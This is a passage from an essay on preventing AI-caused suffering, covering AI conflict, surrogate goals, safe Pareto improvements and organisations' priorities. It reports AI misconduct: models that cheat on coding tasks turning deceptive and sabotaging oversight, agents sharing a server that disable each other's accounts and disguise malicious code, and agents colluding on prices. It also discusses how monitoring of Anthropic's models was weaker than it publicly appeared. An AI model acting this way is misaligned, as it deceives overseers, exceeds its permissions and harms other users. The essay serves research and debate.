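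Wang and colleagues also tested a more ordinary kind of training failure, in which models learned to cheat on real programming tasks. These models scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. If alignment typically fails this way, a misaligned AI is more likely to be dishonest and hard to control than cruel.

Malice might also appear only occasionally. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, is about 90% confident that, on the vast majority of inputs, today's AI systems try to strike a reasonable balance between what developers and users want. RohanS thinks the risk of an existential catastrophe would exceed 10% even if this stayed true of every AI system anyone built, because of what the systems might do on the remaining inputs. One researcher replied that most of the risk probably comes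 from AI with consistently harmful goals, but that rare lapses make such AI considerably more likely. A lapse could do this if, for example, a model helped to train its successor while playing a malicious character.

### Worst-case AI safety

Baumann calls technical work on preventing s-risks from AI "worst-case AI safety". It means designing AI that does not create suffering minds as tools or get drawn into destructive conflicts.

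Part of this work is fail-safe AI, which aims to make the results less terrible if alignment fails. Yudkowsky's principle is an example, since it would limit the result to an ordinary catastrophe when it could otherwise be worse. Other measures would apply to AI that is correctly aligned.

Like DiGiovanni, Baumann thinks this is probably easier than full alignment. But the difference may be small if the hard part is getting any reliable guarantee about how an advanced AI will behave, because both kinds of work would then face the same obstacle. Emergent misalignment suggests that this obstacle is serious, since models trained on flawed code or bad advice about cars picked up malice that their developers did not intend to teach.

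Companies have little reason to work on worst-case safety themselves. A firm cannot sell an AI that doesn't do what customers want, so it will pay for at least some alignment, but it earns nothing by making sure that a failure of its AI wouldn't lead to the worst outcomes. Baumann therefore expects worst-case safety to remain neglected even if many more people work on alignment.

Baumann argues that it would be a "striking coincidence" if ordinary alignment research were also the best way to prevent s-risks. One commenter answered that such coincidences are common in computing, where the same algorithm can sort numbers or words, and that a method that aligns an AI with any goal could align it with avoiding suffering. Someone agreed in a reply but said that in practice people will choose other goals, such as human values or profit.

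In the comment, Gloor also called most of the early technical proposals in *Suffering-focused AI safety* "way too 'clumsy'" compared with the best work on alignment, and by then preferred research on bargaining and threats.

### The present risk

The risk from today's models is easier to assess than the risk from the far more capable systems that could direct the future. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the chance of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report.

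Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It admits that misalignment that appears only in certain situations may take forms that are harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that models may notice they are being tested more often than it believes.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that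 Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says that it redacted nothing and that no conclusion changed.

METR judged the risk of catastrophic harm of any kind. It did not estimate suffering separately or address whether a misaligned model would be indifferent or cruel. Its judgement will probably also go out of date quickly, because it depends so much on what the models could not yet do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, found the catastrophic risk from the July models low in this area too, but METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating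 AI research.

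## Conflict and competition between AI systems, aligned or not

METR judged the risk from one company's models, but a world with advanced AI would probably contain many systems working for different governments and companies. These systems could fight each other even if every one of them did exactly what its owners wanted. The fighting could cause suffering, and so could threats that somebody carried out.

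Conflict might be more common in futures where alignment succeeds. A single misaligned AI that took over the world would have no rivals left on Earth, while governments with aligned AI would still have each other as rivals. This is far from certain, because several misaligned systems might also fight each other.

Suppose each kind of future would contain 10 units of suffering without conflict, and that conflict adds 10 units to a human-directed future and 2 to an AI-directed one. If alignment has a 50% chance of success, conflict causes 37.5% of expected suffering, while human values and the goals of misaligned AI cause about 31% each. Conflict is then the largest source, unless the wars count as a result of human values, which depends on why they start.

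### Why rational parties fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational enemies should do better by agreeing, without fighting, on roughly what a war would have decided. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines what could prevent such agreements.

In Fearon's example, two sides have to divide $100. If they go to war, each pays $20 and has a 50% chance of winning everything. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if side A would win with probability p, and war would cost sides A and B fractions a and b of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − a and p + b. The width of this range is the sum of the two costs, which is 40% of the prize in Fearon's example.

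Private information can prevent a deal. Each side knows more than the other about its own strength and determination, and has a reason to exaggerate both. If both sides were sure of winning, each would value war at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy them both. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50%. The Russians would not have believed Japanese boasts, and Japan could not reveal its plan without making victory less likely.

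Another obstacle is that the sides may not trust each other to keep a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose two sides are dividing $100, and whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either side after the cost of fighting, and no split of the $100 gives both of them that much.

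Fearon also considers whether wars happen because the sides cannot divide what they are fighting over, such as the Spanish throne before the Franco-Prussian War, but finds this explanation less convincing. The sides can usually settle with a payment or a lottery, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that these cases are also commitment problems, because a lottery would settle the matter if each side trusted the other to accept losing.

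### What AI would change

AI could remove some of these obstacles. Two governments might let a program they both trusted inspect their forces and report only the balance of strength, without revealing their war plans. If rivals could read an AI system's code, the system might also be able to prove that it would keep a promise, which no human ruler can do.

But AI could make the obstacles to peaceful agreement worse. Its capabilities are hard to measure, so rivals may disagree about who is stronger. Power may also shift very quickly. A government that expects a rival to become unbeatable next year has a reason to attack now, because the rival cannot credibly promise not to use its advantage later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that private information, and especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the run-up to advanced AI.

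The people who order a war might also lose less by it if machines do the fighting. Suppose each side in Fearon's example thinks it has a 55% chance of winning the $100. If war costs each side $20, each expects to gain $35 from fighting, so both would still prefer an even split. If machines do the fighting and war costs each side only $2, each expects to gain $53, and no split of the $100 can give both sides that much. Only losses that the decision-makers care about discourage war. If the machines could suffer and nobody in charge cared, their suffering would not make a deal more likely.

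The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict* considers a leading state and a challenger that each want as much relative power as possible. It concludes that aligned AI would not greatly increase the chance of conflict. Even if that is right, wars could become rarer and still cause more total suffering if each one were much worse.

### When AI systems would fight anyway

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) defines costly conflict as an outcome that everyone involved likes less than some available alternative. The post is part of a series on when technical work to prevent such conflict would be useful. That work would be pointless if very capable AI systems always found a way to avoid conflict, or if ordinary alignment work was both necessary and sufficient to prevent it.

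Some systems might not want to avoid conflict, for example because they are spiteful, and others might want to avoid it but be unable to. Revealing information and making binding promises would solve Fearon's two main problems, but a system may not adopt the technology for this while its rivals are still dangerous, because openness could expose its weaknesses. Binding promises can also cause conflict. If two systems each commit to accepting no less than 60% of some resource before either learns what the other has done, they cannot reach a deal, even though both reliably keep their promises.

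An aligned system could usually consult its overseers before starting a war, but the series argues that it might still fight in a way they would never endorse on reflection. For that to happen, the system would have to be bad at some part of cooperation or misunderstand what its overseers wanted from a bargain, and consultation would also have to fail. Consultation could fail because the overseers had chosen a flawed design they could no longer change, the AI had distorted their preferences, or a catastrophe had left them unable to intervene.

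One objection is that aligned AI assistants could do this research much faster than people can now. The three researchers accept that much of it can wait and suggest focusing on the urgent parts, such as advising overseers on how to avoid locking in terrible bargaining decisions early on.

Some of the work could help even if alignment fails. If developers train several systems together and keep the one with the highest score, a system can win by doing well or by lowering the others' scores. The training therefore favours spite, whatever else the system ends up wanting. Scoring each system separately would remove this pressure without requiring developers to solve alignment.

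The series deliberately leaves out wars that the overseers would knowingly endorse, because changing the AI would not address the overseers' motives. Those wars depend on what rival leaders want, so they count as a risk from human values. A war that neither side's overseers would endorse is closer to a technical failure. The series also assumes, without argument, that the expected losses from such conflicts are large.

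### Why threats need someone who cares

People and AI systems that care about suffering are vulnerable to threats from those that do not. A threat to torment digital minds would not sway an AI that wants only paperclips, but it might sway one that shares people's concern for suffering. Successful alignment therefore gives others a reason to make some threats of suffering that would otherwise be pointless.

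The threatener could be an AI that is neither cruel nor misaligned and faithfully follows the instructions of an unscrupulous company. If it would gain 50 units when the target gives in and lose 5 units carrying out the threat when the target refuses, the threat is worth making as long as the target gives in more than one time in eleven. If the target gives in half the time, a threatener that always keeps its word will carry out the other half of its threats and cause suffering.

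Threateners would have nothing to gain from a target that could prove it would never give in. But a promise never to give in is hard to keep when the victims are people the target loves, and a threatener who did not believe it might still make the threat and carry it out.

### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is an extra goal given to an AI agent so that anyone threatening the agent will target something harmless. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, use the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning the $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead.

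The figures below are invented. Alice gains $300 if Bob leaves the market, leaving costs Bob $400, and the advertisements would cost him $500. Bob's agent gives in to 60% of threats of either kind.

| | Alice threatens the advertisements | Alice threatens to burn $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's loss if his agent gives in | $400 | $400 |
| Bob's loss if his agent refuses | $500 | $0 |
| Bob's average loss | $440 | $240 |
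| Alice's average gain | $140 | $140 |

Alice does as well as before, and Bob loses $200 less on average. An AI that cares about digital minds could also have a surrogate goal, perhaps to prevent an event as meaningless as the string of characters in Yudkowsky's proposal. A threatener could then threaten to cause that event instead of harming the minds.

This works only if Alice believes that Bob's agent treats the two threats alike. Even then, she has no particular reason to switch to threatening the surrogate goal, since both threats are worth the same to her. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats about advertisements, but if Alice did not know about the surrogate goal, or ignored it, he would have changed how his agent responds to ordinary threats without any benefit.

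Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal by responding to threats to burn money as they would to ordinary threats. They used 101 scenarios, each containing an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. Telling the model about the surrogate goal worked much worse than training it further on matching pairs of threats or splitting the job into three steps. In the three-step method, the model checked whether a message contained a threat to burn money, rewrote it as the equivalent ordinary threat, and answered the rewritten message without seeing the original. Further training and the three-step method matched the model's usual responses about equally well, and the three-step method had the fewest side effects.

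The extra training used GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The tests covered only the target's side of the exchange, so they do not show whether a real threatener would accept the harmless substitute.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes that leave every party at least as well off no matter how the parties would otherwise have behaved. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates these improvements with a version of the game of Chicken, in which two players each dare or swerve. The table gives the payoffs to the first and second player.

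| Choices | Original game | After the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives are the same as before. The extra value comes partly from a third option, conceding completely, which the second player would never normally choose. If the second player does this while the first dares, the first gets 8 and the second gets nothing. The players agree that if the first dares and the second swerves, they will carry out this outcome instead and the first will hand over 3 of the 8 units.

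Every player can gain from the agreement, even if each believes they would have won the original game. By contrast, an ordinary compromise, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves, looks like a loss to a player who expects to win.

The main objection is that players might play the new game differently. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume they would not, because the two games have the same structure. But players may dare more often when a clash does less harm. In one standard solution of the original game, each player dares one time in six and gets 2.67 on average. Playing the new game the same way gives each of them 3.83. If both instead dared 47% of the time, the average would fall back to 2.67, eliminating the benefit.

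The agreement also has to be binding, but one of Fearon's main reasons for war is that parties may be unable to make binding promises. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes another approach, in which each party hands its decision to a program. If the programs would otherwise have ended up in a damaging conflict, they replace it with an outcome that both parties prefer. Each party would still have to rely on the other's program to do this.

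An outcome that is better for the parties to a conflict may do nothing for their victims. If two governments end a war that neither could win, but neither cares about the digital minds it runs, both governments can be better off while the minds suffer as much as before.

### Competition that nobody wants

Competition can end badly without anyone making a threat. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI slowly takes over work and decisions until people can no longer influence what happens, although no system seizes power.

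One argument is that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People can buy coffee because someone needs their work and pays for it, and that income may stop if AI does the work instead. A government funded by taxes on AI companies also has less reason to represent its citizens.

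People could try to resist, but a company that insisted on close human oversight would be slower than its competitors and might go out of business. Companies that profited from AI could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for governments to protect people's role. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is "not sufficient" to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

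Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry about what would happen to people, but competition could also make digital minds suffer, as in the economy of copied brains that Sotala and Gloor discuss. Suppose ten companies all use painless digital workers, and a painful method would make products 5% cheaper. Everyone would prefer that nobody use it, but each company's AI correctly advises that the company will fail unless it switches. They all switch, so their market shares stay the same, but all the workers now suffer.

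A ban could prevent this, but only if the government still answered to its citizens, and gradual disempowerment would weaken that accountability. In this example, every AI does what its user wants, yet people would not choose the outcome together. It fits neither a human-directed nor an AI-directed future well.

People might lose influence but keep enough wealth to live comfortably, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the more extreme version, they could no longer afford food or energy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving before it could do nearly all human work, companies and governments would still need people.

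### What groups of AI agents do now

Recent experiments test a milder version of the problem, in which well-behaved models do worse as a group than alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The program could not do both, so the result showed which aim the agents put first.

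With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's did. But on another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the team using the same model scored only 3 points worse on safety than the single agent. The gap on one task therefore does little to predict the gap on another.

On the sepsis task, much of the gap came from agents leaving safety to someone else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix the harmful results they found. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of meeting them. Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help.

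All these agents shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead gave each agent its own user and made the users compete. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent with jobs to run overnight, and their shared budget could not cover all the jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result on average. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not.

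In larger groups, fewer agents did anything. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Adding a leader to rank jobs by value let Claude teams of four and eight outperform the single agent, but nobody could appoint such a leader for the AI systems of rival states.

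A third experiment produced more severe conflict. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite a program on a shared server in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

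Anthropic ran this 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of them one agent had first locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test which language performed best, and the losers gave up their own instructions, roughly as a lottery can settle a dispute over something indivisible. One agent tried to choose a test that seemed neutral but favoured its own language, the kind of private advantage Fearon described.

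Better cooperation between AI systems can also hurt everyone else. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents played a pricing game, each with the goal of maximizing its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's prices to the penny when they had no direct channel.

These results show that agents can do harm together that they would probably not do alone, but the situations tested were very different from war or extortion. Srinivasan and colleagues' agents were not rivals, and the users in *Worse Together* had room to compromise. The agents fighting over the server could lock each other out, but the experiment did not test whether one of them would threaten to cause suffering to get its way. When they made peace, they often asked a human to step in, but the AI systems of two hostile governments may have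 no one whom both would accept.

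## Which kind of work the answer favours

Even if people knew whether human values or misaligned AI would cause more suffering, they would still need to know how much their work could change. In the earlier model, total expected suffering is pH + (1 − p)M, where p is the chance that alignment succeeds, and H and M are the expected suffering in human-directed and AI-directed futures. Work can change any of these three quantities, and it prevents the following amounts of suffering:

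- raising p: the rise in p × (M − H)
- lowering H: p × the cut in H
- lowering M: (1 − p) × the cut in M

Alignment work mainly raises p. Moral work, such as persuading people to care about digital minds, mainly lowers H. Fail-safe designs, which make alignment failures less terrible, lower M.

The table shows how much suffering each kind of work would prevent in two invented cases. In both cases, alignment has a 50% chance of success and total expected suffering is 55 units. Misaligned AI causes about nine-tenths of that suffering in the first case, while human values cause slightly more than half of it in the second.

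| Change | H = 10, M = 100 | H = 60, M = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| p rises by one percentage point | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| H falls by 5% | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| M falls by 5% | 2.5 | 1.25 |

In the first case, moral work would have to cut H by 18% to do as much good as one more percentage point of alignment. In the second, better alignment does slight harm because human-directed futures are worse than the ones they replace.

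The largest source of suffering is not always the best one to work on. If p were 0.3 and H and M were equal, AI-directed futures would account for 70% of expected suffering, but alignment work would not reduce the total. If p were 0.9, H were 20 and M were 100, human-directed futures would account for 64%. Raising p by 0.01 would still prevent 0.8 units of expected suffering, as much as cutting H by 4.4%. Someone who expected to achieve either that increase in p or a 2% cut in H should choose alignment, even though human values would be the main source of suffering.

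The formula for alignment work also assumes that the work leaves H and M unchanged. If the extra point in the first case came with more near misses that raised M from 100 to 102, total suffering would rise slightly, to 55.08.

### Cost and neglect

An extra dollar usually does more in a field with less funding. Suppose that doubling the money spent on alignment always adds five points to p, and doubling the money spent on moral work always cuts H by 5%. If alignment receives $500 million a year and moral work $10 million, a donor with $1 million would increase the first budget by 0.2% and the second by 10%. With H at 10 and M at 100, the donation would prevent about 0.013 units of suffering in alignment and 0.034 in moral work. Moral work would be the better choice even though misaligned AI causes most of the suffering.

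However, a field may be small because it is hard to achieve anything in it. Anthis, who ranked moral work first, called the relative ease of technical research the strongest argument for alignment. But Anthis also thought that careful campaigners could easily outperform most others, because few advocates study which methods work.

### Whether moral progress would last

Moral work prevents suffering in the far future only if its effects last that long. If half the effect of a campaign faded every ten years, and AI locked in people's values after thirty, an eighth of the effect would remain. In the second case, moral work would then prevent about 0.19 units of suffering instead of 1.5. If AI locked in people's values after ten years, half the effect would remain, but campaigners would have less time to persuade anyone.

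Anthis accepted that alignment has an advantage over improving human values, because an AI that stays aligned doesn't need to be aligned again, while people can lose moral progress. But Anthis thought the advantage was small, partly because AI might soon make people's values permanent and partly because there is little sign that societies return to their earlier values.

*Why I'm skeptical of moral circle expansion as a cause area* is more pessimistic. It cites a simulation in which groups that favoured their own members tended to win out over groups that treated everyone alike. A commenter replied that real societies are far more complex and contain some forces that push towards cooperation.

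The same commenter thought that economic changes did more than moral argument to end slavery, and expected cheap plant-based meat to help farmed animals more than persuasion would. By contrast, *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"* treats the antislavery movement as evidence that campaigners can change attitudes widely and for a long time. If the commenter is right, engineers might do more for digital workers than campaigners could, by making painless ones cheaper. That work would still reduce the harm from human indifference, but it is technical.

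### When the remedy does not match the source

Technical choices can limit the damage that bad values do. If developers gave everyone a very capable AI assistant, they would have to decide whether it could harm animals or digital minds when its user asked. A firm restriction might protect more minds than a long campaign to change users' attitudes. *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"* suggests that developers could include questions about digital minds when they ask a powerful AI what the future would be like if they released it. Developers can also train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, which reduces the danger from cruel people without changing their values.

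Institutions can make misaligned AI less likely. DiGiovanni points out that a race to build the first general AI pushes companies to neglect measures against rare disasters. If the companies coordinated, they could spend longer on safety and make it less likely that separately trained AI systems would have incompatible ideas of a fair bargain. Outside reviews such as METR's are another check on misalignment.

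The values of AI developers could matter even if alignment fails. One proposal for making an AI willing to be switched off is to give it the reward it would have received if it had kept running. To calculate that reward, the AI might simulate the future it missed in enough detail to create minds that suffer. Developers who cared about such minds would be more likely to notice the problem. But competition and the limits of the technology would probably determine the most important design choices, whatever the developers valued.

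One commenter on Anthis's 2018 essay therefore suggested that, if the values of AI developers are what matters, a petting zoo at Google DeepMind looks better than abolishing factory farming. Anthis expected such direct approaches to provoke a backlash, and doubted that anyone could move a small professional group very far from the views of the people around it. *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"* also advises caution about campaigns aimed at developers, but gives some reason to continue friendlier outreach where many of them live.

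Asking which of p, H and M a project would change is more useful than asking whether the project is technical or moral. For example, an agreement to slow a race might raise p by two points and give governments time to write welfare rules that cut H by 5%. The agreement would prevent about 2.1 units of suffering in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so people could support it without agreeing on which danger was larger.

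### Targeted and broad work

Targeted work tries to block a particular path to an s-risk. Surrogate goals, for instance, would give threateners a harmless target. Broad work changes values or institutions that affect many paths at once. DiGiovanni considers the difference a matter of degree.

Targeted work has fewer side effects because it changes fewer things, but it depends more on one account of the future being right. Surrogate goals prevent suffering only if AI systems bargain with each other, some of them threaten to cause suffering, their targets adopt surrogate goals, and the threateners accept the substitute. If each of these had a 70% chance given the ones before it, surrogate goals would help in only 24% of futures. People who do such work may also overestimate its benefits by failing to think of everything that could go wrong.

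People doing broad work need to know less about how a disaster would happen. Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, compares broad work to advising someone to exercise, which protects against many diseases without anyone predicting which one the person would get. Ajantaival's risk factors for s-risks include narrow moral concern, fanaticism, and sadism among powerful people.

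Ajantaival expects the worst outcomes when several of these factors occur together, and recommends keeping all of them fairly low instead of trying to eliminate one. But if the worst outcomes needed every factor, eliminating one would be enough. The advice makes more sense if different combinations of factors are dangerous, or if the last traces of each factor are the hardest to remove.

Broad work changes more things, so more can go wrong. In DiGiovanni's example, some people lobby against settling space because of the suffering it might cause, while others lobby for it. Their efforts may cancel out, and both sides might have done better with a compromise. Persuading people that preventing suffering matters most could also backfire if some of them acted rashly on poor predictions. *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"* gives another example, where most Democrats in the United States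 visibly become vegan and some Republicans respond by eating more meat.

Targeted work can also backfire. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes the group's research on when promoting safe Pareto improvements might undermine them.

DiGiovanni finds it unclear which kind of work such uncertainty favours, but thinks that improving institutions is most useful if nothing is about to make the conditions for s-risks permanent, or if nobody could prevent that. Someone who expects AI to permanently shape the future within ten years therefore has more reason to do targeted work on AI than someone who expects it to take a century. Neglect may also be a reason to favour targeted work, since many people already try to reduce political polarisation for other reasons, but few people outside this field work on surrogate goals.

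### Whether wider concern could create more victims

Tomasik warns that people who care about digital minds in a general way may want to create as many happy ones as possible, even if this increases the risk of suffering. He compares them to people who want to preserve wild habitats because they love wild animals, but who give little thought to how much the animals suffer there.

Vinding's *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering* quotes this warning and adds that many classical utilitarians care about animals but still think it is good to breed them for food if their lives contain more happiness than suffering. Some think most lives on factory farms may meet this condition.

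Vinding calculates how much suffering people could accept even if they demanded a great deal of happiness in return. If 10³⁰ beings each live for a hundred years, they live for 10³² years in total. A rule that permits one day of the worst suffering for every ten years of the most sublime happiness would then permit more than 10²⁸ years of agony. If the rule required 10¹⁵ times as much happiness for each day of agony, it would still permit more than 10 trillion years.

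If people cared about more kinds of beings, they might create more of them. Suffering might also be rarer among those beings, but perhaps not by enough to make up for their greater number. Vinding thinks there is a low but significant chance that a narrower moral circle would lead to less suffering for the beings it left out, because people would be less likely to create them.

Even so, Vinding expects widening the moral circle to be quite beneficial on average. Vinding proposes deepening concern for suffering at the same time, since people who opposed suffering but cared only about humans would overlook most victims. Promoting both kinds of concern would be less likely to backfire than promoting either alone.

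Another reply, from *The hidden complexity* post, is that mistaken ideas about what is good for animals or digital minds might do little lasting harm if later generations know more and want to help. This reply would fail if AI made those ideas permanent, which the post considers quite plausible.

The sceptical post argues that evolution favours people who regard life as sacred and have many children, so people with wide moral circles will probably want large populations. But if people who want more life will shape the future anyway, getting them to care about how those lives go might reduce suffering. So the argument gives little reason to keep moral circles narrow.

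Reducing hostility may also be safer than increasing affection. *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"* suggests that harming a being may be easier than helping it, in which case preventing hatred and disgust might matter more than promoting concern. Reducing hostility toward digital minds would also give people no new reason to create more of them.

### Gloor's appeal to alignment researchers

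Gloor thinks that people who worry about suffering should spend less time asking whether alignment work increases or decreases s-risks. Companies would keep trying to align their AI even if altruists stopped helping them. The overall effect of alignment work on s-risks is so uncertain that Gloor expects it to be smaller than the effect of the best targeted measures.

Gloor therefore recommends judging a portfolio of work as a whole, spread across people with different skills and values. Such a portfolio could aim for successful alignment and include enough targeted measures to reduce s-risks overall. In the table, one more point of alignment combined with a 1% cut in M would prevent about 1.4 units of suffering in the first case and 0.15 in the second, where the extra point of alignment alone would do slight harm.

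Gloor wants alignment researchers to help find the targeted measures, because these often depend on how developers build and train AI. One measure, which Yudkowsky proposed, is to avoid designs that could easily change into ones that aim for the worst outcomes. Another is to prevent AI from developing vengeful or sadistic motives.

Gloor also worries about powerful AI systems that have "little to lose". An AI that wanted only paperclips would see an empty universe and a human utopia as almost equally worthless, so it might take reckless risks when bargaining with people.

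The first people to work on s-risks chose the problem because the possible outcomes were so terrible, and did not necessarily have the right skills for it. Gloor thought they still understood modern AI much less well than alignment researchers did. The gap has probably narrowed, since the Center on Long-Term Risk later collaborated on the original study of emergent misalignment. Gloor also thought that perhaps nobody yet knew enough about future AI to design good safeguards. If so, alignment researchers would be the most likely to notice when that changed.

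Gloor's appeal does not depend on everyone putting suffering first. A researcher who mainly wants a flourishing future might still work on a safeguard that takes little effort and matters greatly to others. But the portfolio reduces suffering only if somebody adds safeguards that work. If every alignment researcher left them to someone else, the portfolio would contain only ordinary alignment work.

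The proposal deals with suffering that AI systems would cause directly, and leaves the problem of human neglect of other minds for others to work on. Gloor thinks values and culture may be easier to influence and that working on them takes less technical knowledge, but that changes in them will last only if humanity stays in control. This is why the formula for moral work multiplies the cut in H by p.

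### What organisations do now

In 2025, experimental researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk led work on inoculation prompting, in which developers take training examples that contain a bad behaviour and add an instruction asking for it. The model then tends to associate the behaviour with that instruction and is less likely to misbehave without it. The researchers have also studied whether training on zero-sum games makes a model spiteful.

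The group has also started drafting policies that would make future AI systems more likely to use safe Pareto improvements, and planned to turn them into concrete requests to AI companies in 2026. Other research examines when such projects would reduce s-risks and when they might increase them. The group's leadership changed twice in 2025, and its work to build a community of researchers suffered. For 2026 it hoped to raise $400,000, partly to hire one to three experimental researchers and one person to study backfire risks. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page, updated in October 2026, its funders include individual donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Macroscopic Ventures and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

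The Center for Reducing Suffering works more on values. Its post *Why Donate to the Center for Reducing Suffering?* (2025) describes the organisation's main subjects as suffering-focused ethics and preventing worst-case outcomes, including s-risks. The Center publishes free books and essays. Its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) set a goal of $200,000 and announced a second introductory fellowship on s-risks. Individual donors provide all of the Center's funding.

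But the two groups' priorities overlap. The Center for Reducing Suffering also published Ajantaival's essay, which lists safer AI design and safeguards against malevolent people, as well as greater concern for suffering, among the promising kinds of work. Ajantaival stresses that the field has no clear consensus on which work is most promising.

Forethought does related work but does not concentrate on s-risks. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) includes plans for further work with AI companies on safeguards against people using AI to seize power, and for research on the governance of space. Forethought also planned to study when people could make deals with AI systems to reduce the risk of a misaligned AI takeover.
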